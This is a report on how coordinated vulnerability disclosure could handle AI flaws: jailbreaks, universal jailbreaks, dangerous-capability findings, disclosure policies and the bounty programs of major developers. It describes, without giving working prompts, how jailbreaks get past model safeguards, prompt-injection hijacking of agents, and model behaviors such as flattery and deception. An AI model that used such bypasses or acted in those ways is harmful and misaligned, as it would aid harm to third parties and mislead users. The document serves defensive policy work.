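# Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws found by evaluators in different countries

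## How software flaws are disclosed, and what AI evaluators find

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling a security flaw in software. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it once it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. The practice developed around software such as operating systems and browsers. People who test AI models now find other kinds of problems: ways past the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, and evidence that a model can give serious help with something dangerous. The tester may be in London, the company that trained the model in California or Hangzhou, and the company that runs it for customers somewhere else. How much of the software practice works for these findings is an open question, and answering it requires understanding how the practice handles an ordinary bug.

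### One bug, from discovery to publication

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the handbook of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, names the roles in disclosure. A finder discovers the flaw, a vendor makes or maintains the product, and a deployer, often the user, has to install the repair. Sometimes a coordinator, such as CERT/CC itself, passes the report between the finder and the affected parties and arranges publication.

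In this case, Martin Smolar, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, found a bug in Reloader, a program from the Taiwanese company Howyar Technologies. Most modern PCs have a protection called Secure Boot, which allows only programs with a trusted signature to run before the operating system starts. Microsoft had signed Reloader, so PCs would run it. But Reloader then loaded a second program without checking whether it was signed. According to ESET (2025), an attacker could use the flaw to run malicious code before the operating system started, whichever operating system the machine had.

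ESET took the finding to CERT/CC in June 2024. A coordinator made sense because several companies sold recovery software with the same weakness; Security Affairs lists products from Wasay, CES and SignalComputer, among others. CERT/CC contacted the vendors, as well as organizations that had not written the faulty code but would have to deal with its consequences. The advisory by Sarvepalli (2025) of CERT/CC shows that CERT/CC notified the security team for the firmware standard on July 23 and the Linux company Red Hat a week later. Coordinators do not have to take every case. CERT/CC checks a report first, and may decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.

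The next step is triage, in which the vendor or coordinator works out whether the report is true and how urgent it is. Triage usually happens out of public view, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes how it should work in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*. A report needs a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. The vendor follows the steps, contacts the finder if they don't work, and grades the severity. Some reports are closed at this stage because they are duplicates or don't describe security flaws. Under the toolkit's model policy, the vendor commits to replying to the finder within 5 working days and aims to triage the report within 10. Many vendors struggle to keep up. In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, Walshe and Simpson (2022) drew on 39 survey responses and eight interviews with people who run disclosure programs, and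 found that large volumes of poor reports still took up their time.

At least three of the vendors shipped corrected versions whose version numbers end in the date November 27, 2024. But old copies of Reloader still carried a valid Microsoft signature, so an attacker could copy one onto a target PC. On January 14, 2025, Microsoft therefore revoked the old files, adding them to a list of programs that a PC with Secure Boot must refuse to start.

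By then CERT/CC had assigned the bug a public reference number, CVE-2024-7344, according to Mondoo's *Cert CC*. ESET published its findings on January 16, two days after the revocation and about seven months after it reported the flaw. The time between report and publication is called the embargo, during which those who know of a flaw agree not to publish it. CERT/CC released an advisory under the same number, thanking Smolar by name and listing who was affected. Users still had to update their machines. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7344* warned that a machine stayed open to the attack until its own copy of the revocation list was up to date, even though Red Hat had never shipped the faulty program.

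### Why the practice is a compromise

The two simpler policies are to publish everything about a flaw immediately or to tell nobody. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reproduces CERT/CC's judgment that research supports neither. Immediate publication gives attackers a working method while users can do nothing about it. With secrecy, someone else may find the same flaw, and even a finished fix does little good if the vendor releases it quietly, because users who haven't heard of a problem rarely hurry to install the fix.

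In the 1990s many researchers believed that vendors failed to act on private reports, so they posted full details to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq to force vendors to fix the flaws. Vendors called this irresponsible. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise policy of publishing after a set period whether or not the vendor had a fix ready. This gave vendors time to work on a fix and assured finders that the flaw would be made public. The older name for coordinated disclosure, "responsible disclosure", is going out of use. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* prefers "coordinated" because at least two parties with different interests have to work together.

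CERT/CC was created after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through the early internet in November 1988 and hit about 6,000 computers. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that two researchers, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating work at Berkeley and MIT. Scherlis then proposed a standing team to the head of DARPA, the US defense research agency. DARPA (1988) announced the team that December, with its center at Carnegie Mellon. Its reasoning, which still holds, was that no single organization could keep experts on every kind of computer, so the center's job was to know whom to call. That job included getting security flaws repaired from the start. About fifteen months after the announcement, Bridge's *CERT* (1990) described the hardest problems in a computer emergency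 as communication and coordination, more than technology. The center was also American from the beginning, and the US government funds it, according to a CERT/CC presentation to the UEFI Forum.

Two international standards later codified the practice. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), better known as ISO/IEC 29147, covers how a vendor should receive reports and tell users about the repair. ISO/IEC 30111 covers what the vendor does between those two steps. Its European edition, CEN's *Information technology* (2020), covers preparation, receipt, verification, development of the remedy, release and follow-up.

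ISO standards 29147 and 30111 both address vendors, and 29147 addresses only vendors who choose to practice disclosure. They offer limited help to a finder whose flaw has no vendor, or an unwilling one. Their planned replacements may change that. *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, a revision of 29147 that ISO registered in October 2025, would apply to anyone who practices disclosure. *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, a working draft to replace 30111, has a similarly wide scope.

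### A number for the flaw, and a score

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number for one software vulnerability. The CVE program began in 1999. Each identifier has a record that names at least one product and gives the type of flaw. The identifier and record are meant to help a vendor in Taiwan, a researcher in Bratislava and a hospital's IT department be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability.

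Only a CVE Numbering Authority may issue a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these authorities include vendors, open source projects, research groups, national response teams and coordinators, each with a defined scope. The authority whose scope fits best, often the vendor of the faulty product, gets the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher-level body called a Root decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, has someone else assign the number. The program began in the United States and had 24 numbering authorities in 2016. In May 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 510, nearly all of them spread over 42 countries. Top-level control has spread less. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks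 Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA was the program's sole sponsor and MITRE, a nonprofit with US government funding, ran it.

The rules count flaws as separate vulnerabilities if they are "independently fixable". Two products that fail because they share the same faulty code share one number. If they fail in similar ways through separate code, each should get its own. The rules also forbid an authority from refusing a number merely because the technology is AI, but that leaves open whether a given AI flaw qualifies.

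A flaw's identifier does not show how severe the flaw is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades severity from 0 to 10. CVE-2024-7344 scored 6.7, according to The Hacker News' *New UEFI Secure Boot Vulnerability* (2025). That is in the medium band, 4.0 to 6.9, on the scale in SingCERT's *Security Bulletin 15 July 2026* (2026). However, NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". For example, a severe flaw poses no threat if nobody runs the program that contains it.

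### What evaluators find in AI models

Dempsey and Grotto, at Stanford, have already argued for applying these disclosure practices to AI. Their paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, had in view attacks on the AI system itself, such as poisoning its training data or stealing a copy of the model. But much of what evaluators now report concerns a system that works smoothly and helps its user harm somebody else.

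A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving such help. Suppose a school builds a homework tutor on a language model and wants it to explain methods without giving away the answers to next week's test. As safeguards, the developer can train the model to refuse, and the school can add a filter that blocks any reply that matches the answer key.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In the school's case, a pupil might get the answers by presenting the request as part of a story. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The pupil would have found one if the same story also got the tutor to reveal the answers in every other subject, the teacher's private notes and everything else it should withhold. Real safeguards are meant to block things like help with weapons or computer break-ins. A universal jailbreak of those safeguards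 is much more serious than an ordinary one, because whoever has it does not need to find a new method for each request.

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can give serious help with a harmful task, whether or not a safeguard failed. For example, an evaluator might give a model a practice program that security teachers have deliberately filled with security flaws, and the model might find every flaw unaided. Nobody has tricked the model or been harmed, so the result is closer to a measurement than a bug report. It becomes worrying if the model can do the same with real software, such as a bank's.

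These findings come from many kinds of evaluators in many countries. Government testing bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with counterparts in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for deceptive behavior. Companies such as Gray Swan in Pittsburgh and Irregular in Israel sell the same kind of work. University groups, including those at Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich, publish many of the best-known attacks. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates both Chinese and foreign models. Other findings come from individuals, who may live anywhere and have no institution behind them.

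### What a developer can change after release

A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful replies. What people can do about a flaw depends on who holds the weights.

Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are ones that users can reach only through a service the developer controls or licenses. The weights stay on the servers of the developer or of a host, a company that runs the model for customers. After release, the developer still has nearly full control and can tighten a filter, rewrite the standing instructions that go with every conversation, retrain and replace the model, suspend an abusive account, or withdraw the model altogether. Customers don't have to install anything for these changes to take effect. Where another company hosts the model, some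 of these changes may need that company's cooperation.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, and gpt-oss from OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed. The developer can change the copy on its own service, publish a better version, warn users, or take down the official download, but it cannot change the copies people already have. Its safeguards may not survive in those copies, because anyone who has the weights can remove a filter or train the model not to refuse.

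Software flaws also vary in how quickly they can be fixed. CERT/CC notes that companies selling software as an online service can often repair it quickly for most customers, while a flaw in a connected device may need new firmware or even a replacement device, both of which take longer. A closed AI model is similar to an online service. Open-weight models are harder to fix than connected devices, because device owners generally want the repair, while some people keep an old model precisely for what the developer would like to fix.

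### Four assumptions

The Reloader case went well because the flaw was distinct, it had an identifiable owner, it could be fixed, and the fix could reach users.

Reloader's flaw was a single missing check in a particular piece of code. Even in software, one report may turn out to contain several vulnerabilities, which CERT/CC counts among the open problems of disclosure. Jailbreaks are harder to separate into distinct flaws. If an evaluator rewords an attack that the developer has blocked and it works again, that could be a second flaw or the first one still unrepaired. The test of independent fixability is hard to apply here because it assumes that someone can identify what needs fixing.

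Most AI models have a known developer to notify, but a flaw in a widely used method may have no clear owner. CERT/CC faced this problem years ago, when it published a note on a weakness in image classifiers and other machine learning systems, which can give the wrong answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC did not know whom to notify, because the method's inventors had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. A jailbreak that works on models from many developers raises a milder form of the same problem, since at least the main developers are known and can be contacted.

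Howyar and the other vendors could fix the flaw by having their programs load files through the standard functions, which do check signatures. Most jailbreaks have no comparably clean fix. A developer can train a model to refuse the reported prompt, or train a filter to catch it, and still not know how many similar prompts would work. For a dangerous capability, it is unclear what a fix would be, because the model is doing well at something it learned to do, and paying customers may want that same skill.

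The last assumption fails fairly often in ordinary software too. In June 2025 Rich Mirch of the security company Stratascale was credited with finding a flaw in sudo, a tool on most Linux machines, that could let an ordinary user take full control. The maintainers' advisory, posted to a mailing list carried by Openwall (2025), named the corrected version, and Ubuntu released the fix to its users the same day, June 30 (*USN-7604-1*, 2025). Yet on September 29 the US government added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to the GCVE record, and CSA Singapore was still urging people to update in *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*. With open-weight AI models, someone running an old version on a private server can ignore every later one, and no revocation list like Microsoft's will stop the old version from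 starting.

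## Deciding whether a finding should be disclosed like a vulnerability

Before taking any of the steps that ESET took with Reloader, an evaluator has to decide whether they suit the finding. If it tells the developer privately and then waits, people go on using the model without knowing about the problem. The wait is worthwhile if the developer can use the time to fix something, or if publication would mostly help attackers. For many findings about AI models, neither is true. For example, keeping quiet for two months about a chatbot that encourages users' delusions probably protects nobody.

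### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means an attacker can read secrets, make unauthorized changes or stop something from working. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that this definition leaves out much of what goes wrong with machine learning. For example, a model can be biased against a group of people without any attacker. Attacks can also fall outside the CVE system. When the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the problem, but it never got a CVE identifier.

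They proposed a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected behavior outside a model's defined intent and scope. Both are defined in the model card, where a developer describes what a model is for and how well it works. The intent should include measurable targets where possible. In one of the paper's examples, the target for a malware detector is to miss no more than a tenth of malicious files for its larger customers. The scope lists known problems that the developer will not or cannot fix within a year.

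To report a flaw, a finder submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer checks that the samples are sound, then decides whether they fall within the card's scope and violate its intent. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential company data before ruling. In ordinary software disclosure, according to the paper, a finder can only go public if the vendor rejects the report.

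This process considers a model's mistakes together, because everyone expects a model to make some. A spam filter that misses one email, or even a few thousand, may only need its next scheduled retraining. A simple method for getting any email past the filter is much more useful to report than those individual misses.

The weakness is that the developer writes the card. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's card for its model was sparse because Mistral intended other companies to adapt the model and build it into their own systems. A developer can also rule out a class of reports by stating that a model has no protections. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a "common use" clause that would bring a widespread use into scope even if the developer had never listed it.

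By 2026, "flaw" could also mean, more broadly, any condition or behavior of an AI system that breaches a stated or implied safety or security policy. Including implied policies makes it harder for a company that sells a chatbot for children to escape criticism by leaving its model card blank. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to breach security. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer's address to anyone who claims to be a courier. This flaw is also a vulnerability because strangers can exploit it. Putting the chatbot on the shop's website creates a hazard, a situation that could plausibly lead to harm. If a stalker then uses the chatbot to find somebody, that event is an incident.

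### Transluce's policy

Definitions alone don't tell an evaluator whom to contact or how long to wait, but one standard now requires evaluators to settle this in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum issued the standard, AEF-1, in December 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The forum is a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover in those evaluations. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists several early adopters of the standard, including METR. The joint network of governments, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, has not issued an equivalent. Its guidance for evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), excludes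 the testing of safeguards.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, implements requirement 5.4 by dividing findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it, gain meaningful help from it, and so cause concrete harm in the near term.
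- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Conventional security holes usually qualify for vulnerability-style disclosure. A small minority of safeguard weaknesses also qualify. These are either tied to high-priority dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or broad enough to be used for them, as universal jailbreaks are.

For these vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the affected developer first and the public later. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after notifying the developer before it tells the public. The two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If Transluce reasonably believes that a vulnerability is transferable, meaning that it also affects other developers' models, it may, but does not have to, tell those developers and the companies that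 host the affected systems.

Most other problems with a model's behavior or safeguards count as behavioral flaws. The policy's examples include flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists or the problem is still scientifically unsolved, and whether the developer is likely to act during the waiting period. It also considers whether keeping the flaw secret would make the public safer, since people who know about it may be able to choose a safer product.

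The policy has five exceptions. For example, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a weapon, especially when nobody can patch the model. It may also redact personal information and hold back some of the prompts that worked. Holding back prompts helps with checking repairs, because a developer that has every prompt could block exactly those and leave the underlying weakness in place.

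The other two exceptions concern the relationship with the developer. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that has a pattern of retaliating against good-faith researchers, or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor (a promise not to punish such researchers). This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy. The last exception covers confidentiality agreements, which evaluators often sign when they get special access to a model. Where an agreement conflicts with Transluce's policy, the agreement takes precedence, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy whether the 60-day limit applies to a given finding.

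Evaluators can negotiate better terms. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and also follows AEF-1, does not let developers redact results to hide unfavorable findings. When SecureBio itself withholds information, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

The evaluator's independence matters because so much depends on the evaluator's judgment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules, partly because its checklist covers current employment by the developer but has no specific question about pending job offers. An evaluator hoping for a job with the developer could be tempted to accept a longer delay, or to conclude that an embarrassing finding needs a private warning first.

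### Sorting five findings

The three approaches can be compared on five invented findings.

| Finding | CVE program's definition | Cattell and colleagues | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot shows one customer parts of another's conversation | Vulnerability | Flaw | Security vulnerability |
| A universal jailbreak | Doubtful | Flaw, if the card promises refusals | Security vulnerability |
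| A narrow jailbreak that yields textbook facts | Probably not | Flaw, if the card promises refusals | Behavioral flaw |
| A model flatters its users | No | Flaw, if the card promises candor | Behavioral flaw |
| A model is unexpectedly good at a dangerous task | No | Arguable | Fits neither category well |

Only the leak gets the same answer throughout. It breaches confidentiality, no sensible developer would describe it as intended, and the developer can repair the software that keeps conversations apart. Leaks from the model itself are harder to repair. Researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data. Cattell and colleagues class this flaw as a systematic error, but the researchers still handled it like a software bug, telling OpenAI privately and publishing after 90 days.

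The universal jailbreak leaks no secrets and leaves the service running, so it fits the CVE definition only if bypassing a safeguard counts as damage to the system's integrity. Under Cattell and colleagues' test, the same jailbreak could be a flaw in one model but out of scope for another that its developer released without protections. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but they may not meet its condition that a specific fix must exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google considers disclosure programs the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. They reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If Google is right, few universal jailbreaks would strictly meet Transluce's condition. The sensible reading of that condition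 is that blocking the reported method counts as a fix, even if a similar one might still work, because it denies attackers a method that somebody has already found.

Suppose a narrow jailbreak gets a model to break its developer's rules and explain how a common poison affects the body, which any pharmacology textbook also explains. Cattell and colleagues would call this a flaw because the developer has broken a promise. Transluce would treat it as a behavioral flaw and might publish it immediately, since an attacker has gained nothing. The finding is minor because of what the answer contains, but a narrow jailbreak can be serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. An evaluator should therefore check whether the method also gets more dangerous answers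 before deciding that it is harmless.

It is easier to decide how to disclose flattery. If a model praises every business plan it is given, malicious people gain little from knowing that, while customers may want to know immediately. The hard part is showing that the behavior is a pattern, since one fawning reply could be an ordinary mistake. A report therefore needs a fair sample of conversations, including those in which the model was frank.

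Suppose a model, with no jailbreak, breaks into a practice computer network far more skillfully than its documentation suggests. The behavior is unexpected, as Cattell and colleagues' definition requires, but the developer of a general-purpose model could answer that security work was always within its scope. Under Transluce's policy, the finding fails the condition about a fix, and it doesn't look much like a behavioral flaw either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an approach that is more useful here, although it was designed for tests of biological risk. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information in a finding by audience, rather than sorting whole findings. Main results and limitations can usually be public, in-depth methods go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model stay private. An evaluator could then publish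 that a model has a dangerous skill while restricting the details of the test, without waiting for a fix that may never come. Deciding which governments should be told more is a separate step.

These disagreements matter most when the finder and the developer use different tests for what counts as a vulnerability. An evaluator in London could send a universal jailbreak to a company abroad and set a 60-day disclosure deadline, while the company closes the report because its rules cover only conventional security bugs.

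### A bypass that works some of the time

Whatever the category, the recipient has to be able to confirm the finding. Reloader skipped the signature check every time, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try.

Suppose a bypass works in 12 of 40 tries. The observed success rate is 30%, but another 40 tries would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n tries, its limits are

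(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 40, this comes to (0.348 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or about 18% to 45%.

Even the bottom of that range should worry a developer, because another try takes only a few seconds. If each try is independent and succeeds 18% of the time, someone who tries ten times has an 86% chance of getting through at least once. At 30%, the chance is 97%.

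The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. Suppose the developer changes something, runs the prompt five times and sees five refusals. If the change did nothing, this would still happen 17% of the time if the bypass's true success rate was 30%, and 37% of the time if it was 18%. Twenty refusals in a row are much better evidence, since an unrepaired bypass would produce them less than 0.1% of the time at a 30% success rate and about 2% of the time at 18%.

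A report should therefore give both counts, 12 and 40, and the interval. "Works reliably" is too vague to be useful, and "30%" alone could mean 3 tries in 10 or 300 in 1,000. The report should also state what counted as a success and who judged it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that evaluators should specify the configuration they tested and describe their methods and limitations, while withholding details that would enable misuse. For a closed model, the configuration should include the date, because the developer can change the model without telling users. The evaluator should also save the original outputs, because people outside the company may be unable to reproduce the problem once the developer fixes it.

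The evaluator also needs to explain how the attempts differed, because the interval assumes that each had the same chance of success. If the 40 attempts covered four harmful requests, ten times each, the 12 successes might consist of ten on one request, two on another and none on the rest. Reporting this reliable but narrow jailbreak as a universal one with a 30% success rate would mislead the developer. If the evaluator tried 50 wordings and reported only the best one, part of its success was probably luck. Running that wording again and counting only the new attempts removes this bias.

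Some flaws need far less evidence than others. One confirmed case of a chatbot revealing a stranger's medical records would be enough for most people. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report with a single sample, although the developer could reject it on statistical grounds or ask for more data.

### Can recipients cope with a wide definition?

Walshe and Simpson found that disclosure programs for ordinary software already spend a lot of time on poor reports. A definition that includes flattery and bias will bring in many more, and Cattell and colleagues expect ordinary model errors to make up a significant share of reports. There could be many serious reports too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A small team reading every report might take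 weeks to reach the most important one.

The usual reply is to sort reports before they take up much time. Cattell and colleagues propose a standard template and a system that automatically reruns the submitted samples, which would quickly filter out reports that cannot be reproduced. Valid samples would become part of the developer's own tests, which would catch the flaw if it came back in a later version. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a companion to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, called for standard reports and a central body to triage them. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, is an early attempt to build part of this.

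Early sorting answers only part of the objection. A computer can easily rerun a prompt, but deciding whether the answer would really help someone build a weapon may take a biologist or a security specialist, and the reports that need one are often the most important. The sorter also needs to be trustworthy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to understate severity, since admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. An appeal to an independent panel would help, but it would take up more of experts' time.

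A broad definition of a flaw is more workable if it determines only what people may report, and a narrower definition determines which reports get private notice and a deadline. Transluce's two categories come close to this arrangement. Its staff can publish a finding about flattery without first sending it to the developer's security team, and reserve the 60-day process for problems that attackers could use.

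## Reporting to the developer

An evaluator who decides that a finding should be reported privately needs a contact at the developer. Finding one is often straightforward for an ordinary software bug, because many companies publish a security contact and many run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. Jailbreaks are harder to report. Some developers exclude them from their programs, and some that pay for them require the finder to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) first. Evaluators should read the terms before submitting anything, since such an agreement can prevent them from publishing the finding later.

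The report is much like any other disclosure report. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks finders to submit one problem per report and to include its type and severity, the steps to reproduce it, its potential impact, any suggested remedy and any plans to publish. For a jailbreak, the evaluator would add the success counts, the model version and the test dates.

### How many AI companies accept reports

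In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting channels at 264 companies. They built the list from products that the market research firm Gartner had placed in nine AI-related categories. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and a database of security.txt files, in which websites list their security contacts, and then checked the company's own site. They found no channel, not even an email address, for 96 companies (36%).

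Of the 168 companies with a reporting channel, only 48 (29%) mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies. That is 18% of the full list of companies. Companies that build models did much better than the rest, as 8% of them had no channel and 48% addressed AI. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The figures for particular kinds of flaw come from far fewer policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and 3 of them (27%) put it in scope. Ten mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider copies a company's model by querying it, and 9 of them (90%) put it in scope. Most policies mentioned neither problem, so these percentages don't describe the 48 companies that addressed AI, let alone all 264. The samples are also so small that if one company that excluded jailbreaks started to accept them, the 27% would become 36%. Still, the gap is wide,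 and Piao and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that model extraction threatens the company's own intellectual property.

Companies' most common reasons for excluding AI problems were that the finder could show no real security impact and that the model was behaving as expected. Five policies excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and two excluded problems that nobody could patch.

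A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one in which hostile text could make the assistant run an attacker's code. The study put 115 companies in the group whose policies don't mention AI. A finder can write to them but cannot know beforehand whether they will accept the report.

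### Five developers compared

The study's data end in August 2025, and the largest developers have changed their programs since. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed five of these developers in August 2026 and concluded that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table combines their account with the two companies' own pages. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

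| Channel | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Payment for a jailbreak | Freedom to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | No, but the rules give an email address for them | None offered | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic, CBRN bounty, by invitation | Universal ones | Up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber program for Fable 5 | Yes, from anyone | None | Yes, once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
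| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No | None, though other AI risks can earn rewards | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty, by application | Universal ones, for biology | $50,000 | NDA |
| Google | No; users can flag single responses | None | No agreed terms |
| Meta | No | None | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No, but the rules give an email address for them | None | No agreed terms |

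Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for bounty programs that run all year instead of for a month or two. OpenAI had already moved in that direction on July 9, when it made its biology bounty an ongoing private program with rolling applications and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants still have to sign an NDA. Under the terms of the earlier round, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the full $25,000 went only to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all five test questions. Any award for fewer answers was at OpenAI's discretion.

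They also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. That is a little too strong for Anthropic. Its public bounty excludes jailbreaks under the May 2026 rules, but the company invites people to email them with enough detail for staff to replicate. The 2025 policy gives a different address for the same purpose. In May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal biological-threat jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and public forums, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

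A reporting address is of little use if nobody answers the emails. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's address to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may not reply because they fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. One unanswered email can't show whether this is right, because having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same result.

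In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone plants text that hijacks another person's AI agent and, for instance, leaks that person's data. The attack must work at least half the time. A hijack that succeeded 12 times in 40 would not qualify, even though an attacker who tried it on a thousand people would expect about 300 victims. Jailbreaks are out of scope whatever their success rate, except in OpenAI's private campaigns. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix.

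*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top payout to that amount in November 2026 for exceptional critical findings. This is more than three times the reward it announced in July for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. Piao and colleagues found two further reasons in Google's rules, which are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may not be feasible to mitigate jailbreaks fully.

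The point about sessions makes sense for conventional security, where the usual victim is another customer. If a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, nobody else is worse off. But the point fails for the jailbreaks that worry evaluators most, because the potential victims of a weapon are not in the session.

Google's better argument is that fixing jailbreaks is infeasible, but this doesn't fully support its position. OpenAI also told bounty hunters that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly, yet it still pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. A developer that can't eliminate jailbreaks may still want to hear about a method that works today, so that it can block the method, watch for accounts that use it, and test the next model against it.

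Google instead relies on feedback tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in the user's country. Google doesn't acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns on the form that it may take no action. Both tools deal with one response at a time, so an evaluator has no place to explain that the same method works on hundreds of requests.

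### What the finder gives up

The bounty programs that pay for jailbreaks also restrict what participants can say about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's CBRN program, which forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Unlike with an ordinary embargo, which eventually ends, the finder may have to wait indefinitely to disclose a flaw under these terms. It is also unclear whether the finder may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

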